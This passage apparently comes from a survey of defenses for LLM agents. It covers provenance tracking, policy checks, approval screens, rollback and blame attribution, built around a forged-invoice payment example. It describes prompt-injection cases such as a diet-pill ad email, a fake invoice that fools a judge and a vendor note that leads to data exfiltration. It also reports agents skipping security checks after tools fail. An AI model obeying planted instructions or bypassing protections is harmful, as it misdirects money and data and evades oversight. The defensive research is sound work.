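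Passant handles only monotone queries, so it can't check one that subtracts vendors with a payment stop. It also checks each query separately. An agent could read the receipts with one query and then write a second that inserts plain values into the table of expenses. The second query doesn't read any receipts, so the tax rule wouldn't apply to it. The grounding rule would still stop it, because that rule requires a receipt. A company that wrote the tax rule and forgot the grounding rule would have a gap that an agent could fall into by accident. (DataLawyer, an earlier system, supports policies that refer to other queries, but Summers and Wu report that it more than doubles the running time of every query.)

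### From queries to tool calls

The payment agent works like the agent with two queries. It reads rows as text and then requests a payment with plain values. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends Data Flow Control to such agents by treating the harness's records as a database. Each tool has an input table and an output table. A tool call counts as a new row in the input table, and the system checks that row before the tool runs.

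In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. The agent has to open its email to get a checkout code, where it finds an advertisement with an instruction to buy diet pills. A call to buy the pills looks normal on its own. The policy requires the product to come from the matching row of the user's order history, so the harness blocks the call.

The harness then returns the failed condition, an explanation and the names of the tables that the arguments should come from. The agent has to write its next attempt as an SQL query over those tables. For the payment, that might be:

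```
INSERT INTO PayInput
SELECT d.account, i.amount
FROM DirectoryOutput d JOIN InvoiceOutput i ON d.vendor = i.vendor
WHERE d.vendor = 'Acme'
```

This replaces a call of unknown origin with one whose arguments have an exact polynomial, vi. But the polynomial covers only the values. The email was in the model's context when the model wrote the query, so the email may have influenced which rows the query selects.

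On four benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 30–74% of cases without the system and in 0.2–14% with it, while agents completed up to 12.7% more tasks. On AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks, no attacks succeeded with the system, and agents completed more tasks than they did without a defense. But the policies were written for individual tasks. The policy for the shirt, for example, names both the shirt and the order history. A language model drafted the policies from the user's request, using examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. The results therefore show how much a good policy helps when one already exists for the task.

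Steering an agent towards a call the policy allows can also do harm. If Acme really has changed banks, the policy blocks version B's correct payment, and the feedback leads the agent to pay the old account. When the account number is new, it would be safer to stop and ask a person.

### Patterns learned from earlier runs

Agent-Sentry doesn't need a policy for each task, because it learns from past runs what normal calls look like. For every argument, the agent reports a set of sources (the user's request or particular earlier calls) and whether it copied the value, derived it or generated it. The harness gets these reports by adding fields to each tool's description, and it removes them before the tool runs. A call then goes through up to three layers:

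1. A classifier examines the pattern of sources and earlier calls, without interpreting any text that the agent retrieved. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. If the call is ambiguous, a program looks up its sensitive arguments, such as account numbers and recipients, in a list of values from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if the values are on the list and come from trusted sources.
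3. A language model judges the remaining calls. It gets the user's request, the call, the reported sources and short excerpts from any untrusted text.

The second layer isn't enough on its own, as an example from Sequeira and colleagues shows. In some of their tasks, the user wants to email Lily. In others, the user wants to delete a calendar event, and an injection tells the agent to email Lily. A list of permitted addresses must either include Lily and let the attack through or exclude her and block the legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry can take into account that in the attack, her address came from a tool result and the user never asked for an email.

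The first layer has two versions. One uses XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. The other uses 11 hand-written tests, such as whether an argument came from a tool that has never supplied it before, and searches past runs for combinations of test results that occur only in attacks or only in legitimate calls. This second version allows any call that matches no known combination, even if the call is an attack.

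Agent-Sentry's headline results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn come from the hand-written tests. For the legitimate runs allowed, the table of overall results gives 95.1% and a breakdown by type of agent gives 95.4%. More importantly, Sequeira and colleagues set up the system on the same runs that they then tested it on. They did this to match rival systems, whose policies also draw on the full benchmark, but the results on new runs are a better guide to actual use:

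| Runs used for setup | First layer | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test runs themselves | Hand-written tests | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Mostly other runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Hand-written tests | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Mostly other runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | XGBoost | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Only runs from a larger benchmark | Hand-written tests | 95.0% | 79.1% |
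| Only runs from a larger benchmark | XGBoost | 90.9% | 64.4% |

The defense blocks nearly as many attacks on new runs, but many more legitimate runs fail, partly because AgentDojo and AgentDyn supplied only 126 legitimate runs. The larger benchmark, which Sequeira and colleagues built, has 3,299. On new tasks from that benchmark, the XGBoost version blocked 96.8% of attacks, allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs, and sent only 3.1% of its decisions to the judge.

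In version A, the account comes from the directory, a trusted source that contains 4471, so Agent-Sentry would probably allow the payment. In version B, the account comes from an outside email and isn't on the list, so the judge would probably decide. The judge is instructed to block a value from a passage that gives orders and to allow one that comes from ordinary content and serves the user's goal. If the email tells the agent to disregard the directory, the judge should block the payment. If the email simply gives 9083 as Acme's account, the email looks like an ordinary bill. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number can get past the judge.

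Because an attacker may influence the agent's reports, Agent-Sentry checks whether a value the agent attributes to a trusted source appears there. It also searches earlier untrusted results for the value, and treats a source it can't identify as untrusted. Like other comparisons with the documents' contents, these checks would expose a false source for 9083 but not for the amount. Sequeira and colleagues say that the checks reduce but don't remove the dependence on self-reports. They suggest training models to report sources accurately or using a separate model to track them.

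Another solution is to have ordinary code work out where each argument came from. In *ToolFence* (2026), a controller labels each argument as coming from the user, from a named tool or from the model, and passes the labels to a judging model. An argument is labelled with a tool's name if its value was copied from that tool's output. This avoids relying on the agent to report its own sources, but an attacker could still influence an argument without any text being copied into it.

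*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a checker called PACT that tracks the sources and trust level of every value. When values combine, the result gets all their sources and their lowest trust level. In effect, each argument gets its own taint mark. PACT then checks each argument against the requirements for its role. For example, a company could require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted amount. Version A would then pass even if the harness counted the email as a source of the amount, and version B would fail. If the whole call had a single mark, both would fail.

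### Arguments that need a source

Many tool-call arguments have no source to check. An agent writing an email should compose the text itself but should not make up the recipient. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls arguments like the recipient derivable and arguments like the text generative. The paper's system, ProvenanceGuard, requires evidence only for derivable arguments. It is meant to catch honest mistakes, not attacks.

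Before a call that would change something outside the agent, ProvenanceGuard asks a language model up to three questions:

1. Does the tool suit the current step of the task? If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends him money doesn't.
2. Can every derivable argument be worked out from the user's request or earlier tool results? The value needn't appear word for word. For example, $1,700 follows from two months' rent at $850 a month.
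3. Do the request and the results so far leave only one reasonable action? If the user writes "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay, decline or ask.

A failed check blocks the call, and the harness can then ask the user what to do. The prompt for the third question leaves out the agent's proposed call so that the model doesn't simply justify it.

In version A, both arguments have a source and nothing suggests a different payment, so the call should pass. Version B also passes the second check, because 9083 appears in an earlier tool result and ProvenanceGuard doesn't assess how trustworthy that result is. The third check could catch it, because the directory supports a payment to 4471, the email supports one to 9083, and the context doesn't settle which is right. Asking the user is a good response whether the email is forged or Acme has changed banks, but it happens only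 if the judging model detects the conflict.

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asks a model whether the action is misaligned. They used 11 language models as judges and two sets of recorded runs:

| | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Bad runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
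| Good runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The runs from Agent-SafetyBench mostly involve requests that leave out necessary information, which the third question is meant to catch. The improvement is smaller on WorkBench, which has a broader mix of errors, and it depends on the judge. With GPT-5 as the judge, ProvenanceGuard missed 7.4% of the bad runs, compared with 2.3% for the single prompt, but it stopped far fewer successful runs. The increase in good runs stopped on Agent-SafetyBench isn't statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase.

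The tests may also overstate how well the first check works. ProvenanceGuard needs the agent's current step as input, and the recorded runs didn't include it. GPT-5 reconstructed the steps afterwards with the agent's call in view, so it may have described steps that fit the call. If an agent's plan is wrong, ProvenanceGuard can approve a call that fits the plan but goes against the user's request. It also doesn't check composed text, so an email with a false statement could go to the right recipient.

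Each case took an average of 3.6 model calls and cost about 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for the single prompt. The delay was about 3 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own machine. Such a delay is acceptable for a bank transfer but would be tiresome for someone whose agent edits files all day.

### Trusted values that the user didn't choose

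A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send a summary to her manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A provenance check approves the email because the directory is a trusted source.

Their system, IntentFlow, also checks each argument that determines whom or what a call reaches against a list of what the user authorized. It stopped all 50 test cases with wrong values from trusted material, while a provenance check alone let them all through. The researchers supplied the lists for these tests, so the results don't show how well a model could draw up such a list from a user's request.

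The payment can go wrong in the same way if a directory row is out of date. Version A then sends the money to the wrong account, even though the account number's provenance is flawless. Comparing the payment with the user's request wouldn't help much, because "Pay Acme's bill" doesn't include an account number. IntentFlow resolves names with a directory that people maintain by hand, and that directory could be out of date too.

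IntentFlow can refer a doubtful call to a person instead of blocking it. In a test with 30 legitimate tasks involving web addresses, the version that blocks doubtful calls completed 14, and the version that asks a person completed 28. Neither let any of the 30 attacks through. But Ameur and colleagues counted every referral as if the person had answered correctly.

### What the approver gets to see

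People often answer approval requests incorrectly or don't read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, reports that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what it will do.

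A provenance record can make an approval request more informative. In version B, an overseer asked only to approve a $1,200 payment to Acme would probably agree. With provenance, she could also see that the account number, 9083, appears only in an email from outside the company, and that the directory lists 4471. She could then phone Acme on a number she already has and ask whether it has changed banks, since she couldn't learn that from the agent's records.

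*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such information helps. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the problem appears only in the file's history.

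Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of approval screen:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
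| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last two screens contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of linking the history to the action. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the linked screen reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it is unclear from this study whether linking helps. Most of the overall drop in unsafe approvals came from showing people the arguments, the restriction and the history. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

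Linking made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. An example of such a chain is a payment that relies on Monday's memory note, which relies on an email. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation in these cases.

The statements of consequences in the user study were all correct, but in practice a program has to produce them from the record. When an agent writes a new file, Hossain and colleagues' program lists the sources of everything the agent used to write it as the file's sources. This is lineage with the black-box assumption. In a separate test, the program detected 107 of 120 violations. It found 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 60% without the links between files and their sources. When the program blocked calls by itself,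 one agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, and the agent completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104.

Nobody has yet tested whether people notice when this kind of screen is wrong. An overseer who trusts it might approve a payment because the program failed to list the email among the payment's sources. Unsafe requests were also much more common in the study than they would be in an ordinary accounts department. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, because people who have approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading the evidence.

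## Undoing the effects of a bad input

Checks before a payment can only use what the company knows at the time. Suppose the payment went through and the company learns a week later that the email e was a forgery. The overseer has to work out which results still hold without the email and how to repair the others.

### Setting the email to zero

If a database query had produced the payment, she could remove the email by setting its variable in the provenance polynomial to 0:

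- Version A: uvi + uve = uvi + 0 = uvi
- Version B: uei + ue² = 0 + 0 = 0

Version A's payment still has the derivation that uses the invoice, and version B's has none left. By the evaluation theorem for semirings, setting the email's variable to 0 gives the same answer as deleting the email from its table and running every query again. This also works for later results, such as the ledger entry that marks the bill as settled. Its polynomial is the payment's polynomial multiplied by b, so it becomes 0 in version B and keeps the term buvi in version A.

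The PostgreSQL extension ProvSQL can keep such records up to date as the data changes. When a user deletes a row from a tracked table, ProvSQL keeps the row and marks the deletion in its provenance, so the user can undo it later, according to the documentation page *data modification*. With the right setting, ProvSQL also gives each insert statement its own variable and multiplies it into the provenance of every row the statement adds. If a clerk imports 300 vendor accounts with one statement and the file turns out to be fake, setting that statement's variable to 0 removes all 300, along with any result that can't be derived without them.

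### ORCHESTRA

The ORCHESTRA system used provenance in this way for biological databases whose owners disagree about which data is right (Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, *Update Exchange with Mappings and Provenance*). Each research group keeps its own database, and rules called mappings translate rows from one group's format into another's. From time to time a group imports the others' changes and rejects any that fail its own trust conditions.

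The provenance includes both rows and mappings. One row in the paper's example has the provenance m₁(p₃) + m₄(p₁p₂), which means that mapping m₁ derived it from row p₃ and mapping m₄ derived it from p₁ and p₂ together. A group that distrusts p₁ and p₂ still accepts the row because of the first derivation. A group that distrusts p₂ and m₁ rejects it because neither derivation is left. An overseer could treat tools like mappings. If the program that extracts amounts from invoices had a fault, she could set its variable to 0 and find every payment that has no other source for its amount.

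When a group deletes a row, ORCHESTRA updates everything that came from it:

1. It removes every derivation that used the deleted row.
2. If an affected row has no derivations left, it deletes that row.
3. If the row still has a derivation, it checks whether the original data is enough to derive the row again, and deletes the row if not.
4. It repeats these steps for the newly deleted rows until nothing changes.

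Step 3 is needed because mappings can form loops, in which two rows each derive from the other. After their original source is gone, the two rows still derive from each other, but not from any remaining source. The same could happen in an agent's memory if two notes cited each other.

An older method, DRed, deletes everything downstream of the deleted row and then tries to derive it again. In a test with five databases of 2,000 entries each, ORCHESTRA's method was faster than rebuilding all the data from scratch until about 80% of the data was deleted. DRed was slower than ORCHESTRA's method in every case and was faster than rebuilding only when less than half of the data was deleted.

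When a curator deletes a row that came from another group, ORCHESTRA adds it to a table of rejections, because otherwise the next import could bring it back (Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, *Provenance in ORCHESTRA*). Agents need a similar record of rejections. If the overseer deletes a memory note with account 9083 but the forged email is still in the mailbox, the agent can read the email again and write the same note.

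The curator may also want the deletion to extend to the row's sources. *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* studies this reverse problem of finding source rows whose deletion removes an unwanted result with as little other damage as possible. ORCHESTRA deletes a source row only if that has no side effects on the groups the user names. Otherwise, it relies on the table of rejections.

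This depends on the sources reporting their changes. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) points out that ORCHESTRA's provenance can go stale if a group changes its data without publishing the change. In the payment example, if another department corrects Acme's directory row without announcing it, the polynomial uvi still contains the old v, and nothing prompts the overseer to set v to 0.

### Retro and selective re-execution

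Setting e to 0 shows that version B's payment disappears, but not what the agent would have done without the email. To find that out, somebody has to rerun the agent. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang et al., 2010) describes Retro, a system that does this for whole computers after a break-in. Retro keeps snapshots of the files on a Linux machine and a graph of which programs read and wrote what. Once an administrator has identified the intruder's first action, Retro restores the files that action changed and treats the action as if it had never happened. It then reruns the legitimate programs whose inputs are now different, and continues with whatever those programs affected.

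Retro saves a lot of work by not rerunning programs whose relevant inputs haven't changed. For example, suppose an intruder adds an account to the password file, and Alice logs in later. The login program reads a file that the intruder altered, but it uses only Alice's entry, so Retro doesn't need to rerun it. An earlier system, Taser, relied on taint tracking and could wrongly revert hundreds or thousands of files. Its users could exempt some items from tracking, but then it missed parts of attacks.

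In six of ten attack scenarios, Retro repaired the system without any help from the user. In two others the user had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the last two the user had to redo some operations by hand. With recording on, a website for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day, and the heaviest workloads ran up to 127% slower and produced up to 150 gigabytes.

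Retro's shortcut wouldn't help much with an agent. Kim and colleagues could tell which entry of the password file the login program used, but nobody can say with certainty which part of its context a language model used. Removing the email changes the context of every later call in the same conversation, so to be safe the overseer would have to rerun them all. She could skip some calls based on an estimate of which inputs mattered, but then the repair would be only as reliable as the estimate.

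### Repairing an agent's memory

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to repair an agent's run without replaying all of it. Deleting a bad memory doesn't correct what the agent has already derived from it, while clearing the whole memory destroys good notes too. Their method, dependency-guided rollback repair, begins after somebody has identified the faulty memory. It also needs a harness that records which memories and tool results each step relied on. It then works as follows:

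1. It follows the recorded dependencies forward from the faulty memory, or from the step that wrote it. It ignores links that record only the order of events.
2. It looks for independent support. A claim, plan or answer can stay if at least one of its direct sources is neither faulty nor downstream of the fault. A user's message doesn't count here, because it starts a step without verifying it. A tool call can stay if the plan behind it stays.
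3. It deletes the faulty memory. It also quarantines some of the memories derived from it, which means keeping them for auditors but hiding them from the agent. A memory goes into quarantine if it has lost its support and still contains a specific detail, such as an account number, that comes only from the fault.
4. It selects the unsupported steps that could have affected the final answer and replays them in their original order, with the old results of the sound steps as context.

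For the main test, Wang, Yu and colleagues made 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, and planted faults in the memory of an agent that ran on GPT-4o. The faults were malicious memories, outdated memories, memories that belonged to another user, and bad summaries. A case counts as recovered if the new answer contains all the right facts and none of the faulty ones. To measure recurrence, they repeated the last request in each recovered case, using the repaired memory. The fourth column of this table counts the cases that were right both times.

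| Method | Recovered | Recurrence, as a share of recovered cases | Right both times, as a share of all cases | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| The same, but replaying every step it can | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |
| A language model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Tracing causes, without cleaning the memory | 60.7% | 34.1% | 40% | 4.7 |
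| Clearing the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |

Dependency-guided repair recovers more cases with about 40% fewer model calls than the strongest competitor, which lets a language model judge what to fix. But its repairs are less durable, and the competitor gets more cases right both times. Recurring failures were concentrated among outdated memories, where the recurrence rate was 78%. For a payment agent, durability probably matters more than saving a few calls, since the agent must pay Acme again next month.

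The method recovered 68% of 50 harder cases adapted from another benchmark, and only 5.9% of those it recovered failed again. The next best method recovered 54%. Most of these cases had several faulty memories. All these figures come from a single run of each method.

### One clean source or all of them

The support check in step 2 accepts a step if at least one of its sources is clean, even when the step needed two. Wang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a plan that fixes both a destination and a budget. The plan stays if it cites one clean source, even if that source covers only the destination and the budget came from the faulty memory.

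In a polynomial, this is the difference between addition and multiplication. Take the payment on Thursday, when the agent used a memory note m for the account number and an invoice i′ for the amount. Its polynomial is u′i′m, so setting m to 0 gives 0. The support check in effect adds the sources, leaving out the user's request. With m = 0 that gives

i′ + 0 = i′,

which isn't 0. If the plan cites both the note and the invoice, it passes, and the payment to 9083 stays with it.

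Requiring at least one clean source for each argument of the call would be better than requiring every source to be clean. In version A, the invoice alone supports the amount, which is a good reason to keep the payment whether or not the email influenced it. The rule would be v · (i + e) for version A and m · i′ for Thursday's payment. It would also have to check that the source contains the right value, because the plan in version B might cite the directory, which is clean but gives a different account number.

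Without the support check, the method recovered only four more of the 150 cases (88.0% instead of 85.3%), needed 14% more model calls, and kept 98.6% of the harmless memories instead of all of them. So the lenient check did little harm on this benchmark. The tests provide less evidence about quarantine, because the method quarantined none of the 143 derived memories that came under suspicion. Of these, 141 passed a similar check, which does count a user's message as support.

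### Keeping the fact that lost

Deleting a bad note can leave a gap if the note replaced a good one. Suppose the agent's memory contained "Acme's account is 4471" until the forged email led the agent to overwrite it with 9083. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) proposes a memory that keeps both. When two facts conflict, one becomes the current fact and the other goes into an audit row, which ordinary searches skip but an auditor can still read. The current fact may be the newer one, the one with more evidence, the one a person confirms or the one a written rule selects. If the overseer learns that 9083 was false, she can restore 4471 from the audit row.

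Each fact in TOKI has a semiring annotation for its provenance, and when two facts conflict, the winner gets the sum of both annotations. If account 4471 came from the directory (annotated v) and account 9083 came from the email (annotated e) and won, the current fact is annotated v + e. Setting e to 0 to remove the email leaves v, as though the directory supported 9083. The sum records which sources took part in the conflict, so to test whether 9083 still has support, she needs the annotation it had before the conflict.

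Some memory systems use a language model to choose between competing entries, and its output may differ when it is run again. Wang proves, for a formal model of such memories, that replays can be consistent only if the system logs every output together with the facts and settings that produced it. But a repair changes some of those facts, so the old output no longer applies.

### Holding actions back until the task is finished

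So far the effects to undo have been notes, files and rows that the company controls. It is much harder to undo an action outside the company, such as a payment or an email, so Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, delay these actions. Their system borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either all take effect or none do:

1. While the agent works, Cordon applies its file changes to a separate copy and puts outgoing messages and other external actions in a queue called the outbox. It also records which earlier results each of them came from.
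2. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks the whole task against the company's policies and the permissions that the user gave.
3. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and sends what is in the outbox. If not, it discards both.

In the main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message for the team's chat. Each tool call is reasonable on its own, and the problem is visible only from the chain that links the key to the message.

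In version B, the payment to 9083 would wait in the outbox with a link to the email. If the overseer phoned Acme in the meantime and discovered the forgery, she could cancel the payment and there would be nothing to recover. This works only if the rest of the task can wait too. If the agent has to enter the bank's confirmation number in the ledger, the payment must go out before the task is complete. A delay of a few minutes also doesn't help if the company discovers the forgery a week later.

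Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 harmful workflows, built by combining nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of risk, such as a command that deletes many files. An unprotected agent carried out all 45 harmful actions, and Cordon stopped them all. For comparison, they wrote small programs called strategy adapters that each imitate one kind of defense, such as a sandbox or an output filter. The adapters stopped 14 of the harmful actions, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards.

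These 14 combine the results of nine partial defenses, each tested alone on its own five workflows, so a company that used several together might do better. The same people designed both the workflows and the rules that Cordon enforces. But Cordon doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. On selected tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agent completed 90% and 100% with Cordon, compared with 87.5% and 100% without it.

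The rollback tests ran 15 trials across five scripted failures. In each trial, the agent's bad step changed some files, the system rolled it back, and a check showed whether the work could continue. Cordon passed all 15 and took about 4 milliseconds per rollback. Its rollback is fast because the changes were never in the real files, so it only has to discard a copy. Two common commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, passed none of the trials and left a median of 73 differences behind. With another command that removed untracked files, Git passed 12 trials and failed the other three because it hadn't restored a file's permissions. None of the trials required Cordon to undo an action that had already left the outbox.

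### Why a sent payment can't be rolled back

A rollback restores an earlier copy of some data. The company can do that with its own files but not with a transfer, which is recorded in the banks' ledgers, and whoever owns account 9083 may already have moved the money. The company can instead take a compensating action, a new action meant to offset the old one, such as asking its bank to recall the transfer. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to sagas, a 1987 method for database tasks that run too long to be a single transaction.

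Unlike a rollback, a compensating action can fail, and it may require somebody else's consent. It can also be only partial. If the agent emailed a confidential invoice to an outsider, it can send a second email asking the outsider to delete the first, but the outsider may already have read the invoice. If a repair changes what a user would have seen on the screen, Retro only sends that user a list of the differences. When Retro has no suitable compensating action, as with a network connection to another machine, it stops and prompts the administrator for instructions.

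The overseer therefore can't treat a polynomial with a variable set to 0 as a description of the company's accounts. In the earlier example, where two payments total $2,000, removing version B's payment leaves $800. That is what the company should have paid on the evidence it still accepts, but the bank statement shows $2,000. She needs both figures because the difference, $1,200, is the amount to recover. Acme's bill is also unpaid, so she has to remove the ledger entry that marks it as settled and arrange a new payment to 4471.

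### Replaying a run without paying twice

Replaying part of a run can cause new harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) warns that agents can repeat actions after a rollback, including payments. Ordinary programs avoid this with an idempotency key, a unique code attached to a request so that the bank can recognize a repeat and ignore it. But an agent's model writes the request anew each time. If the overseer replays version A without the email, the model may again request pay(4471, 1200) but with a different message to the payee. A key computed from the text of the request would then differ too, and Acme could get the money twice. It would be safer for the harness to compute the key from the bill number.

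A restart often wouldn't fix the problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude analyze 95 failed runs of agent teams. Restoring the agents' own state to the point just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or a policy that the agents would have followed again.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work while keeping a summary of what went wrong. The system saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it can choose a saved point to return to, and the system adds the summary to the restored context. On 82 engineering tasks, agents that could rewind completed more than agents that carried on from where they were or started over with notes from previous attempts.

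AgentRewind discards everything after the chosen point, including work that didn't depend on the mistake. It is designed for an agent's own errors and would be risky after an attack, because the agent writes the summary while the bad input is still in its context, and could easily include account 9083 again. AgentRewind doesn't undo network requests or other effects outside the workspace. It does avoid repeating those from before the chosen point, because it restores their results from its log.

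Other recovery systems are more specialized. Zhuang and colleagues mention WebRollback, which returns a web browser to an earlier page, and DeltaBox, which restores the files and running programs of a sandbox. Wang, Yu and colleagues consider MemoRepair the closest to their own method. It withdraws memories derived from a bad one and rebuilds them from the remaining sources, but it doesn't decide which tool calls to run again.

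A repaired run needs the same checks as the original. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) made security-related tools fail on purpose, such as a scanner that looks for confidential data before an upload. In 41 of 249 runs, the agent worked around the failure and skipped the protection, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random failures. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, which hid the problem.

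The proposed remedy, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the action it protects instead of to a particular sequence of steps, and rechecks it just before the action. In later tests, agents broke a requirement 97 times without ARGUS and never in the 576 runs planned with it. This check would matter if the vendor directory were unavailable during the replay of version B, because the agent might search old emails for Acme's account and find 9083 again. The user's approval of the original payment also shouldn't carry over to the new one. In scripted cases that included payments, ARGUS rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated permission.

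## Assigning blame after a failure

If the bank can't recover the $1,200 from account 9083, somebody has to bear the loss. The overseer needs to know which inputs or steps caused the payment, how much each contributed, and who must answer for the loss. Database theory defines causes and how to measure their contributions, and these definitions work if the overseer can find out what would have happened with different inputs. Who must answer for the loss also depends on what each person should have done, which nobody can calculate from the payment's inputs.

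### Causes and shares in a database

Removing one input at a time misses the invoice and the email in version A. Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causes solves this problem by allowing other changes first, and Meliou and colleagues adapted it to database queries in 2010. For a monotone query, an input x is an actual cause of a result if there is a set Γ of other inputs, called a contingency, that meets two conditions:

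1. Removing Γ leaves the result in place.
2. Removing x as well makes the result disappear.

The responsibility of x is 1/(1 + |Γ|), where Γ is the smallest contingency for x. If x has no contingency, its responsibility is 0. The actual causes of a result are exactly the inputs that belong to at least one of its minimal witnesses.

In version A, removing either the request u or the directory row v alone makes the payment disappear, so Γ is empty and each has responsibility 1. The invoice i becomes decisive only after the email e is removed, and vice versa, so each has responsibility 1/2. In version B, u and e each have responsibility 1, and the invoice has none because u and e are enough for the payment without it.

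The Shapley values from the earlier example instead divide a fixed total among the inputs. In version A, for instance, the request u gets 5/12 because adding it completes the payment in 10 of the 24 possible orders.

| Input | Version A, responsibility | Version A, Shapley value | Version B, responsibility | Version B, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 5/12 | 1 | 1/2 |
| v | 1 | 5/12 | 0 | 0 |
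| i | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1 | 1/2 |

The two measures can differ a lot. If a third document also stated the amount in version A, the invoice's responsibility would fall to 1/3 and its Shapley value to 1/30. Under the strict policy, where the invoice and the email must agree, all four inputs have responsibility 1 but a Shapley value of only 1/4. Responsibility better reflects how close an input came to being decisive, while Shapley values suit cases where several parties have to split a bill.

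Neither score measures fault. The user's request scores highest in both versions, although the user only asked the agent to pay a real bill. Meliou and colleagues let the investigator treat some inputs as fixed background that can't be a cause. If the overseer treats u this way, the email's Shapley value in version B rises to 1. In version A, the directory row then gets 2/3 and the two documents get 1/6 each, which seems about right if the row was out of date. But this assumes that the user is not to blame, so the overseer would miss the real cause if the user had typed the wrong vendor's name. The scores are also the same whether the email was forged or Acme really had changed banks.

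### Finding the step that went wrong

These calculations require a known query. With an agent, one has to find out what the model would have done. Most researchers have studied the agent's steps instead of its inputs, a task they call failure attribution. Much of this work starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. Experts read each log and marked the agent and step they considered decisive.

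*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition behind these labels. A step is a decisive error if the task succeeds when somebody corrects the action at that step, keeps everything before it and lets the agents continue from there. The label goes to the earliest such step. Testing this requires a rerun, but the experts had only the logs to judge from.

Language models at first identified the step that caused the failure in about 26% of the logs in one part of the benchmark and 9% in the other. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52% and 29% with a system called CHIEF. CHIEF turns the log into a graph with edges for the data that passes between steps, then follows a wrong value back to the first step that produced it from correct inputs. This resembles tracing a value's provenance, except that a language model builds the graph, and CHIEF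 reasons about what a correction would have changed without running the corrected version.

Some high scores come from always blaming the last step of a run, without reading anything. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this rule on three sets of failures by customer-service agents. It was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and no other method they tested on those sets did better.

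Most of these agents failed by giving up. To label a failure, Naagarajan and Streif replayed the run and looked for the agent's first change to the database that made the correct final state unreachable. For one model, only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. They labeled the rest at the point where the agent gave up, which was nearly always at the end of the run. On failures with a confirmed step, rules that picked a step by its position did barely better than guessing. On one set, a judging model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% once its prompt explained that giving up counts as the decisive step, so most of its errors had come from not knowing that definition.

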